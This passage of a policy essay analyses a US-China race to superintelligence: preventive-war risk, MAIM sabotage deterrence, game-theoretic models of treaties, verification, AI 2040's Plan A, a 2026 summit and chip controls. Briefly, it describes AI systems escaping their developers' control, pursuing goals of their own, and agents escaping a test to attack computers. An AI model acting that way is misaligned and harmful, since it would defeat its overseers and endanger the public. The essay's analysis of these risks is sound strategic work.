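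Their argument starts from their opponents' assumptions. They grant that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect their survival. They then argue that these assumptions, which are supposed to justify a race, imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. Anyone who accepts the assumptions will find it hard to dismiss the argument as naive about China. But it has no force against people who want America to lead in AI for other reasons, such as economic growth.

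### What would make the advantage decisive

Katzke and Futerman think the advantage would have to arrive suddenly to be decisive. If military power grew gradually, rivals could build their own systems and roughly keep up, or they could see what was coming and interfere. ASI would also have to defeat nuclear retaliation, because although the United States might win an all-out war with China, it isn't willing to lose a major city to do so.

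Removing a rival's nuclear deterrent would be very hard. If a surprise attack destroyed 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads, roughly the size of China's in 2025, 30 would survive. Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, thinks that even swarms of tiny drones would probably leave dozens of warheads usable. He adds that a country can protect its nuclear command systems from cyberattack by cutting them off from outside networks. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that nuclear powers could adopt countermeasures that even ASI would struggle to overcome.

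Aschenbrenner could reply that a superintelligence might invent weapons nobody has thought of. That is possible, but a government would then be taking enormous risks based on a guess about unknown weapons.

### Why a rival might strike first

Nuclear powers are reasonably safe from each other because enough of their weapons would survive a surprise attack to devastate the attacker. In a 1990 joint statement, the United States and the Soviet Union aimed to reduce the incentive for a first strike by prioritizing "highly survivable" weapons. Chinese strategists also see mutual vulnerability as a basis for stability, according to Katzke and Futerman. An American project that could end mutual vulnerability would therefore threaten the Chinese state's survival, whatever American leaders intended. Amodei's phrase "eternal 1991" would not reassure Beijing, because the Soviet Union dissolved that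 year.

China could not safely wait until ASI was finished, because by then it would have no defence. It could threaten to attack unless America stopped, or attack the data centres and chip factories the project needed. Such an attack might use cyberweapons, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman accept that a full nuclear war would be as bad for China as American ASI. But Chinese leaders might bet that a limited attack would lead only to a limited war, because America would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange.

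Theft would be less drastic than force. If American security is poor, China can steal the research or the finished model and keep up, so America gains no decisive lead. But security strict enough to prevent theft would remove China's main alternative to force, and it would concentrate the work at a few sites, which China could destroy more easily.

This is a problem for Aschenbrenner, who thinks that the need to stop Chinese spies alone would justify a government project. The dilemma leaves some middle ground, though. China might steal enough to stay only a few months behind and decide that this was safer than war. Delaney points out that a stolen model might not make China fully competitive, because China has less computing power to run it on.

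Katzke and Futerman see only three conditions under which America could race without a serious risk of great-power war:

1. China doesn't understand what ASI would mean.
2. The United States can hide how close it is.
3. China thinks it is likely enough to win that it needn't attack.

They reject all three. They argue that if China doesn't understand ASI, it isn't racing to build it, and America has no reason to race either. They think secrecy is unlikely to work because China could watch electricity use, supply chains, construction and the movements of researchers. Finally, they argue that China would expect to win only if the race were very close, and then America would have no lead to use for safety work.

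Their answers on secrecy and on a close race are good. Their answer on Chinese ignorance is weaker, because Aschenbrenner fears that China will recognize AGI's importance later, and a country could decide to build its lead while its rival was still unaware. But a public AGI Manhattan Project would probably alert China.

China might also understand the danger but be too afraid of America to act. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear war. Katzke and Futerman can reply that the American threat is uncertain, but the threat from ASI is uncertain too.

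### How likely is a preventive war?

A preventive war is one that a state starts because it fears being much weaker later. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, provide a framework of variables that affect this risk for AGI. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on their work, give several reasons to doubt that such a war would happen:

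- Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.
- Cyberattacks might not destroy a rival's programme.
- It is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power to stop an activity that looks harmless.

They don't find these reasons conclusive. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see that its rival's AI was undergoing an intelligence explosion. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims the island. A race could turn a crisis there into a war even if no one decided to attack a data centre.

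Rendall and his colleagues also warn that a state that feared a disarming attack might prepare to launch its nuclear weapons sooner or hand part of the launch decision to a machine. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system, known as the "dead hand", to ensure retaliation. Such precautions would make an accidental war more likely, even if ASI could not disarm anyone.

History gives only limited support to the fear of attack. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither target country had nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union learned about the Manhattan Project while it was under way and responded by stealing its secrets and starting its own bomb programme. It was then America's ally and could hardly have bombed the project's sites, so its response doesn't show what China would do. In the Intelligence Rising games, states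 that were behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players didn't face the real consequences of war. A preventive war seems far from certain, but even a modest chance of war between nuclear powers is a serious drawback of Aschenbrenner's plan, and one he has to justify.

### Loss of control

Katzke and Futerman argue that the premise of a decisive military advantage makes losing control of ASI both more likely and worse, though they take no position on how likely it is overall.

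Losing control of an AI system would be worse if the system could defeat any country's armed forces, because it could also defeat those of the country that built it. Nobody could then rely on an army to stop it.

The claim about probability needs a longer argument. To be decisive, ASI would have to outmatch rival AI systems as well as armies, so its developer would need to get far ahead very quickly, most plausibly through an intelligence explosion. Control methods that worked on earlier systems might then fail on much more capable ones, and developers would have little time to invent replacements. Katzke and Futerman also expect a military ASI to pursue goals on its own, since that is part of what would make it powerful.

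The last step is debatable, because an AI system might help a country win by designing weapons that people could inspect before building them. Even so, the argument reveals a tension in Aschenbrenner's case. He relies on very fast progress to show that a lead of a few months could be decisive. He also needs safety research to speed up by about as much, or the same progress will leave developers with systems they don't know how to control.

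A government might still choose to build ASI. Katzke and Futerman imagine American leaders who think they have a 90% chance of controlling it. These leaders also think there is a 20% chance that China will build ASI if the US doesn't, which they expect would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If they consider those outcomes equally bad, they would see a 10% risk of disaster from building ASI and a 20% risk from holding back. Leaders who cared only about their country's survival would build it.

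The possibility of war changes this calculation. If building ASI also brought a separate chance *w* of an equally disastrous war, the chance of avoiding disaster would fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × (1 − *w*). Holding back would be safer once *w* rose above about 11%. Nobody knows the true figures, but accounting for war could reverse the conclusion that racing is safer. Katzke and Futerman think the combined dangers are great enough to make the situation a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

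### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025, three months after *The Manhattan Trap*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They also reject an AGI Manhattan Project because they expect rivals to attack it, but they think governments could use the threat of attack to keep the peace.

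"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, named after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which each side can destroy the other. Under MAIM, each state would sabotage any foreign AI project that threatened to give its owner dominance. Suppose American developers began letting thousands of AI systems carry out AI research without people. China might first covertly sabotage a training run. If the work continued, China could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and eventually to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. If American leaders expected this response, they might not let the automated research begin.

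MAIM only loosely resembles nuclear deterrence because it depends on stopping a project before it succeeds, not on retaliating after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to American efforts to prevent Iran from building a bomb. To make MAIM more stable, they want states to explain in advance what would provoke them, accept inspections and avoid hardening AI projects against sabotage in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends building data centres in remote areas so that an attack would kill fewer people.

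To deter a rival from building superintelligence, a state must be able to see how close the rival is. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips and data centres are easy to count but do not reliably show this. DeepSeek's January 2025 model surprised American officials because much of the progress came from better algorithms. The United States might attack China over chips stockpiled for an ordinary cloud service, or its spies might miss a real breakthrough. Spying on a rival's progress can also turn into stealing its technology. If each side expects the other to attack as soon as it sees a breakthrough, both have a reason to attack first. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions whether great powers could tell when a rival was near the threshold.

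Even with good information, it is unclear what should trigger an attack. David Abecassis works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), Abecassis considers Hendrycks's suggested red line, fully automated AI research. AI systems already do part of this research and will probably take over more of it gradually. A state could keep taking steps too small to justify an attack, and by the time AI research was fully automated, a rival might have very little time to respond. Progress toward the red line is also hard to measure. METR's November figure for how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work was only an estimate, even though METR had access to the company's internal data, and a foreign intelligence agency would usually know less.

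Abecassis also doubts that sabotage would stop a determined government. If someone corrupts a training run, developers can return to a saved copy of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he has seen, America and China constantly sabotage each other's projects, and both projects continue, but more slowly. A government that thinks its survival depends on ASI would probably accept a delay. To deter it, a rival would have to threaten something it values more than its AI project, which could turn a dispute about data centres into a general war.

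Protecting AI projects could speed up this escalation. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only missile attacks would remain a threat. The secure site and strict protection against spies in Aschenbrenner's Project would move America in that direction.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most of these problems come from building ASI and would exist without MAIM. States would spy, misjudge each other and consider sabotage anyway, so it would be better to agree on some rules. They expect fully automated research to take months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time to respond, and they note that frontier data centres are too large and hot to bury easily. They also don't think a red line has to be exact, since no rival has tested how large a cyberattack on America's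 power grid would provoke a nuclear response. They add that the threat of sabotage could slow a determined rival even if nobody carried it out, because it would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that critics of MAIM often describe the dangers of any ASI race, but this doesn't settle whether MAIM would reduce those dangers. Governments that accepted it would plan attacks on each other's data centres and leave their own exposed. The arrangement would probably be most fragile during an intelligence explosion, when a mistake would do the most harm. Hendrycks and Khoja make a better case for inspections and clear communication than for MAIM itself, and governments could adopt both measures without threatening attacks.

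Delaney estimates about a 25% chance that MAIM will work roughly as its supporters predict, a figure he reaches by multiplying three probabilities. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American ASI to leave it nearly powerless. If China does expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it will delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He then gives a 60% chance that America will back down rather than risk a world war.

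The same figures imply a 42% chance of serious Chinese interference and a 17% chance that America refuses to back down afterwards. The 17% includes outcomes short of world war, since the interference might be limited to cyberattacks and America might just move its work underground. These are one analyst's guesses, but they show that someone can doubt that MAIM would bring stability and still take the risk of conflict very seriously.

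Some researchers at RAND would rather reduce what a state could gain or lose in the race. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, reassurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasize resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They think the danger comes from the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage. A country that could ride out a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to race or attack.

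### If AI power spreads gradually

*The Manhattan Trap*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and the argument for racing all depend on the possibility that one state could get far ahead. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 article on electricity, AI and military power in which Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe give reasons to doubt this. Ding and Dafoe treat AI as a general-purpose technology, which affects nearly every part of an economy. Such technologies spread across borders, and countries need time to learn how to use them, so a country can stay competitive without being the first to invent each new version.

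The speed of progress affects the chances of a decisive advantage and of an attack differently. The table extends Delaney's point about how much time China would have to react.

| How long AI takes to transform military power | Could the leader gain a decisive advantage? | What could a rival do? |
|---|---|---|
| Days or weeks | Perhaps | Attack very early, on poor evidence, or miss its chance |
| Months or a few years | Perhaps | Notice the danger and attack, threaten or steal |
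| Decades | Probably not | Catch up by copying and adopting AI |

The risk of a deliberate attack seems greatest when progress takes months or a few years, because the leader could still gain a decisive advantage and the rival would have time to prevent it. This slightly weakens Katzke and Futerman's argument. They say the advantage must be sudden to be decisive, but a very sudden one might give China no time to act. They can reply that the data centres and power plants would be visible long before the breakthrough.

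If AI power spreads over decades, there is little military reason to sprint to ASI, though there would still be good reasons to lead in AI generally. A country that used AI well would have a stronger economy and, in time, stronger armed forces, which is close to what Chessen and Martell want from their Apollo-style programme. Gradual gains can also add up to a large military advantage, like the coalition's 20-to-30-year lead over Iraq in 1991, but China would be far better able than Iraq to keep up. In a July 2026 paper, RAND suggested that countries which lost the sprint to advanced AI might later pull ahead because they managed its risks better.

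Much of the argument in *The Manhattan Trap* would also be weaker. China would have little reason to risk war over a lead it could tolerate, and developers would have more time to study each new system. Katzke and Futerman accept that America can try to keep a general technological advantage without racing to ASI. The ordinary safety concerns would remain, because an AI system could escape its developers' control without being able to defeat an army.

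Gradual progress so far doesn't show which of these futures is more likely. Wildeford and Delaney cited China's steady lag of about six months as a reason to doubt that any country would get far ahead. In the comments on their article, a *Superintelligence Strategy* co-author replied that the important gap is in capability, not time. If an intelligence explosion packed many years of progress into six months, a country six months behind could be hopelessly outmatched. But armies and factories would also have to adopt the technology faster, and they may not be able to.

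The military case for racing fails if ASI wouldn't give its owner a decisive advantage, but the risk of war could remain because it depends on what governments believe. If American leaders announced that the winner of the race would dominate the world, China might believe them and attack to prevent American dominance, even if ASI would never provide that advantage.

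## Cooperation with China

If two governments race mainly because each expects the other to, an agreement to hold back could make both safer. Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would collapse because either side could break out of it too easily. Whether he is right depends on how much a side would gain by cheating and how soon the other would notice.

### What a cheat would gain

A state in a prisoner's dilemma has a reason to cheat on any agreement it signs, whereas a state in a trust dilemma has a reason to cheat only if it expects the other side to.

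Katzke and Futerman argue that ASI is a trust dilemma, because a state that raced alone would still risk war, loss of control and the end of its own political system. They illustrate this with payoffs, where higher is better:

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The state holds back** | 10 | 0 |
| **The state races** | 2 | 1 |

Each cell of the payoff matrix lists both states' payoffs, and the numbers fit the paper's argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. In the usual order, with the row player's payoff first, a state that held back alone would get 2 and the state that raced would get 0, so neither state would have a reason to race.

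Suppose a state thinks there is a chance *q* that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 10*q* on average, and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Holding back is better if *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state could therefore believe that its rival was probably cheating and still do better by holding back. This is why Katzke and Futerman say that verification, or checking that the other side is keeping an agreement, could be far from perfect.

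The threshold depends heavily on the payoffs, though. In this example, holding back alone is only slightly worse than a race, but many supporters of racing would consider Chinese domination far worse. If holding back alone were worth −10, a state would need to be 58% sure that its rival would also hold back, and at −100 it would need to be 93% sure.

The threshold also depends on the payoff for racing alone. If that payoff rises from 2 to 9, the threshold rises from 11% to 50%. If the payoff exceeds 10, a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma.

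In Katzke and Futerman's example, American leaders who see a 10% risk in building ASI and a 20% risk in holding back would need much more trust in China to hold back. They would do so only if they put the chance of China building ASI below 10%, which means being more than 90% sure of Chinese restraint. They need to be this sure because they think ASI is fairly safe for whoever builds it. Leaders need less trust in each other if they believe ASI is more dangerous. If the American leaders put the risk of building it at 50%, they would need to be only 50% sure of Chinese restraint.

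These payoffs also treat each state as a single person, but leaders make the decisions, and they may value dominance more than their citizens do. A leader who controlled ASI would have extraordinary personal power, while everyone would share the risk. Citizens might rate racing alone at 2 while their leader rates it at 12. One such leader could ruin an agreement, because the other side would expect him to cheat. Katzke and Futerman could reply that leaders would also die if humanity went extinct, but that would restrain only leaders who took the risk seriously.

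RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the same choice in more general terms. Two countries each choose between steady and accelerated development. The first to reach AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance of finishing first drops from 50% to *x*.

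A country that accelerates alone expects to gain (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), before counting the shared cost *c*. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is greater than *c*, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. If *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 20%, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. With a shared cost of 15, each country accelerates regardless of what it expects the other to do.

With a shared loss of 30, restraint becomes possible, but the payoffs imply that each country must be more than 80% sure that the other will hold back (24/30 = 0.8). With a loss of 240, the threshold falls to 10%. Cooperation in a trust dilemma can therefore be easy or hard, depending on the size of the shared loss.

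Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, any of which might bring AGI. Countries that hold back may earn more from ordinary AI in the meantime, which gives them a reason to be patient. With a shared cost of 15, those extra earnings must exceed 1 per round to sustain cooperation if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 9 if the chance is 50%. Cooperation therefore gets harder as AGI gets closer. This supports Aschenbrenner's view that the temptation to cheat would be greatest near the end, and it is a good reason to negotiate early.

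Some governments might not want an agreement. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* points out that if leaders think catastrophe is very unlikely, and value winning more than they fear losing, both may prefer a race to a pause. If a win is worth 12, a loss −8 and a pause 0, a race with even odds is worth 2 on average to each side. Inspectors couldn't help in that case, because neither government would see anything to gain from a pause.

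In November 2026, the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly defended cooperation in a two-part article for Just Security. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* argues that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can verify and audit.

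If either the U.S. or China races to build AGI, the rational response for the other is to race too. Each government therefore needs evidence of whether the other is racing. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) proposes shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, which would not require the two governments to trust each other.

### What inspectors could see

An ASI treaty would probably begin with computing power, because chips and data centres are physical objects. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, and frontier data centres are large buildings that use a lot of electricity. The table lists what governments could check and how a cheater might respond.

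| What a treaty might limit | How others could check | How a government might cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Manufacturers' sales records, a register of owners and inspections | Smuggle chips, stockpile them before the treaty or make them secretly |
| Large data centres | Satellite images and construction records | Put one inside a factory that already uses a lot of power |
| Electricity use | Data from the grid and heat visible from above | Spread the work across many small sites |
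| What declared chips are doing | Monitoring devices on the chips, or rerunning samples of the work on trusted machines | Disguise training as ordinary use |
| Research into better algorithms | Whistleblowers, audits and attention to where leading researchers work | Give the work to a small secret team |

The lower rows are harder to check than the upper ones. Satellite images can reveal a data centre, but not whether it is being used to train a superintelligence or to answer customers' questions. Inspectors would need access to the chips, or to records of how the chips were used, to find that out. Algorithms would be even harder to check, because a few people could develop them and carry them out on a small drive.

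Inspections may also expose military secrets. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Katzke and Futerman use, argue that arms control is rare because inspections good enough to catch cheating often reveal too much. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe add that this problem is worst for technologies that are used throughout a country's economy and armed forces and whose military and civilian versions look alike.

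AI in general fits that description so closely that Katzke and Futerman don't expect a treaty on all of it to work. They are more hopeful about a treaty on ASI, because building it would require the largest data centres and because it doesn't exist yet, so no economy relies on it. Governments could also keep training computers separate from those that run military systems, so that inspectors could visit the training computers without seeing the military ones.

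This distinction was more convincing in 2024, when they made it, than it is now. Companies also use the models they sell to ordinary customers to help build the next models. If ASI grows gradually out of commercial AI, there may never be a separate ASI project for inspectors to find. A treaty would then have to cover all frontier development, as Martin and Kelly propose, and inspectors would see more of what companies and armed forces want to hide.

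Katzke and Futerman also acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could train ASI across many scattered sites or with far fewer chips. DeepSeek trained the model behind its early 2025 success on about 2,000 chips. Nobody has built a superintelligence on that scale, but reaching a given level of capability takes fewer and fewer chips, so a chip limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next.

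Outsiders can also see more of American AI development than of Chinese AI development. American companies publish financial accounts, journalists report on their data centres, and former employees criticize them in public. Foreigners learn much less about what happens inside a Chinese state laboratory. America would therefore depend more on inspections than China would, and would have to insist on access that Beijing might see as spying.

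### Is breakout too easy?

Aschenbrenner objects that a country that cheated could get decisively ahead before anyone responded, even if the cheating could be detected. Verification therefore has to detect a violation early enough for the other side to catch up or stop it.

The payoffs above give a rough idea of how reliable verification would need to be. Suppose racing alone is worth 12 and mutual restraint is worth 10, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the other side detects cheating in time, it starts racing too, and the cheater gets only 1. With a chance *d* of timely detection, cheating is worth 12(1 − *d*) + *d* on average, or 12 − 11*d*. That is less than 10 if *d* is above 2/11, or about 18%. Fairly modest verification could therefore deter even a leader who would like to dominate the world from cheating.

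If racing alone is worth 100, however, *d* must be above 91%. Aschenbrenner would probably consider 100 more realistic, since he expects the winner to gain overwhelming power. But anyone who doubts that the winner could control ASI should value racing alone much lower, and may not accept that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

Katzke and Futerman answer that verification could combine several imperfect layers, including satellites, whistleblowers, auditors and devices on chips. A country that cheated would have to get past all of them. If three independent methods each had a 40% chance of catching a violation in time, together they would have about a 78% chance. The layers wouldn't be fully independent, because a government that controls its press and its courts can weaken several at once.

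They also think that the danger of war would discourage cheating and that strong enforcement might be unnecessary. That depends on the two governments agreeing about the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom they quote, supports bombing a rogue data centre if necessary to enforce a moratorium. A treaty that relied on such strikes would have many of the problems of MAIM, though inspectors would give governments better information than spies alone.

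### Plan A

The most detailed recent proposal for an agreement is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026. The nonprofit previously published *AI 2027*, a widely read forecast in which superintelligence leads to disaster. Its announcement of *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments jointly delay it for ten years.

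*A short summary of AI 2040* describes first steps in which each country declares its computing infrastructure and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Companies could probably keep running their existing models, with inspectors checking that they did nothing else. The two governments would use the pause to negotiate.

Development would then resume slowly. Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* reports that several companies in several countries would scale up under the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the six authors, says the companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their safety work. Life would still change very fast, and *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s in the scenario.

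The plan depends on finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing an interview with Kokotajlo for the 80,000 Hours podcast, put the share of computing power in data centres that countries could declare at about 99%.

Even a small share of missing chips could be dangerous. If the world had 20 million advanced AI chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, about three times as many as xAI's Memphis data centre had when it opened in 2024.

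Plan A's main defence against a secret project is that legal development would continue. If every country stopped completely, a secret project could slowly overtake them all, and the danger would grow as the pause went on. Under Plan A, the secret project would compete with legal ones that had more than 60 times as many chips. If the others discovered it, they could speed up and probably overtake it.

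This is a good answer to Aschenbrenner on his own terms. A complete halt to AI would resemble the near-total disarmament he thinks invites cheating. Plan A would leave both countries with large and advanced AI programmes, much more like the 1980s arms control he considers stable.

The comparison fails if a small lead can quickly become a huge one. A hidden group that discovered a much better algorithm might not need 60 times as many chips. A government could also openly break the agreement, expel the inspectors and use its declared data centres at full speed. The proposal includes kill switches and places some data centres in third countries to prevent this. But a government confident of winning within weeks might accept losing some data centres, and one that worried about the other side's kill switches might act first.

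Critics of the plan focus more on its politics. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that an American president can't simply reorganize private companies and bind the country for a decade, because Congress controls federal spending and courts would hear the companies' property claims. He also thinks the scenario neglects how AI could strengthen the Communist Party's hold on China.

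A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement argues that if American leaders believed superintelligence was near and dangerous enough to justify a deal with China, they would be unlikely to leave it to private companies. An agreement meant to prevent an AGI Manhattan Project might therefore lead to a government takeover of those companies anyway.

Others worry that a register of every chip would require a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* compares it to American rules for controlled medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and accept inspections. The comparison seems about right for rules inside one country, but it is little help in working out how to get foreign inspectors into a Chinese data centre, which is the harder part of the plan.

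### The September summit

Critics of racing predict that a government that sees AI as a contest for survival will refuse to cooperate with its rival. The evidence in 2025 seemed to support this prediction. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, described the administration as "aggressively dismissing" global governance of AI, but also argued that neither country could deal with the risks alone.

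Ten months later, the two countries reached a modest agreement. President Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's call for a slowdown. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), fears of a catastrophe for humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda. The two sides agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for telling each other about serious incidents.

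Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's claim that the United States and China would both use "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the American and Chinese governments' versions side by side. The wording is nearly identical, but the Chinese version still uses "AI".

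Some people compared the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which opened in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis had shown how slowly the two governments communicated. The hotline was a useful step toward avoiding an accidental war, but the arms race continued, and the world's nuclear arsenals kept growing until 1986.

The new channel is also rather vaguely defined. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements didn't identify who would staff it or explain what would happen after an alert. Suppose an American company's AI agents escaped a test and began attacking computers around the world. A quick warning might stop China from mistaking this for an American cyberattack. But the warning would also reveal what American models could do, so officials would be tempted to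 delay it unless the two sides had agreed on clear rules.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described further plans on 10 November, before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Better tests could benefit both countries without weakening either's position. Inspectors could also use them if the governments later agreed on limits.

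These steps disprove the claim that race framing makes cooperation impossible, since the American government made an agreement with China while still talking about winning. A narrower claim fits the evidence better: governments in a race will cooperate only where cooperation doesn't slow them down. Neither government accepted a limit on how capable its systems could become. At the September meeting, Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

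That remark supports the critics' argument, since Trump rejected a safety measure and gave the race as his reason. But he has also repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026), so he might have opposed guardrails even if China had no AI industry.

### Chip controls

The US government continued to restrict China's access to chips during the diplomatic talks. Chinese developers had been able to use chips in other countries that they could not import. On 19 November, the last day of the summit in Shenzhen, a rule took effect that requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Morrison Foerster described the change that month in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

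The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American chip controls partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development by controlling the hardware. Many AI safety researchers like this idea because chips are easier to count than algorithms. According to the article, compute governance could restrain everyone, but China gradually became its main target while American officials were also embracing the use of "choke point technologies" against rivals.

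Chip controls have mixed effects on the chances of an agreement:

- They slow Chinese developers, which gives America a larger lead without requiring American companies to go faster.
- They give America something to offer, since it could relax them in exchange for Chinese restraint.
- They push China to make its own chips, and outsiders would find those much harder to count.
- They make American talk of shared safety look like an excuse for keeping China behind.

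Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* identifies the relationship between these controls and the new dialogue as an issue the two governments still need to settle. Beijing will almost certainly raise this issue, because access to chips is worth much more to China than an American promise to share safety methods.

### What China has proposed

China's government has published several proposals for governing AI, though supporters of racing sometimes write as if it had no interest in doing so. The Global AI Governance Initiative, released in October 2023, calls for keeping AI under human control and testing systems according to their level of risk. It also opposes exclusive groups of countries and barriers in the AI supply chain, an obvious reference to American policy. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China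 wanted to base in Shanghai.

Chinese institutions have also done some AI safety work at home. A national safety framework from September 2025 lists loss of control as a danger of AI. It also warns that open models make it easier for misuse to spread, although most leading Chinese developers release such models. The state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models in 2025 and found biological and chemical risks in most of them.

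Chinese officials welcomed the September agreement. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) confirmed the dialogue and the incident channel within hours. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that the government called dialogue with America an "important pathway" for AI. At the summit, Xi said AI must develop under human control.

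It's hard to know how much weight to give China's proposals, because a country that is behind in AI has good reasons to oppose exclusive clubs and ask for shared technology, whether or not it worries about safety. The proposals don't limit the capabilities of AI systems or invite foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres. Still, they give American negotiators some public commitments to test. The negotiators could ask, for example, what China would do to show that a particular system was under human control.

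An earlier episode suggests that the two governments can sometimes restrain themselves without inspectors. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings notes that they negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement but not whether each side would follow the policy. Each government thought it was a good idea for its own reasons. The same approach could work for other measures that make a country safer whatever its rival does, such as keeping people in charge of critical military systems. It would not work for a pause on ASI, because a country that paused might regret it if its rival secretly continued.

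### Does America need a lead first?

Many supporters of racing accept that an agreement might be useful one day, but think America should get further ahead before seeking one. On this view, China has no reason to accept limits while it still hopes to win. Aschenbrenner would wait until China could see that it was losing. Anthropic also thought safety talks were most likely to succeed if America kept its advantage in computing power.

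Others reject arms control altogether. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) emphasizes how much AI could add to a state's power, which is why America and China are both investing so heavily. But this could also be a reason to support arms control, since a state would most like its rival to limit technologies that add greatly to the rival's power.

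A Lawfare article responds directly to the idea of waiting for a lead, arguing that a truce makes more sense when the contest for a powerful military technology is closer. If the two countries are nearly level, neither can be confident of winning, and both can avoid a dangerous gamble by reaching the technology at about the same time. A truce would require a country with a large lead to give up something it expected to win.

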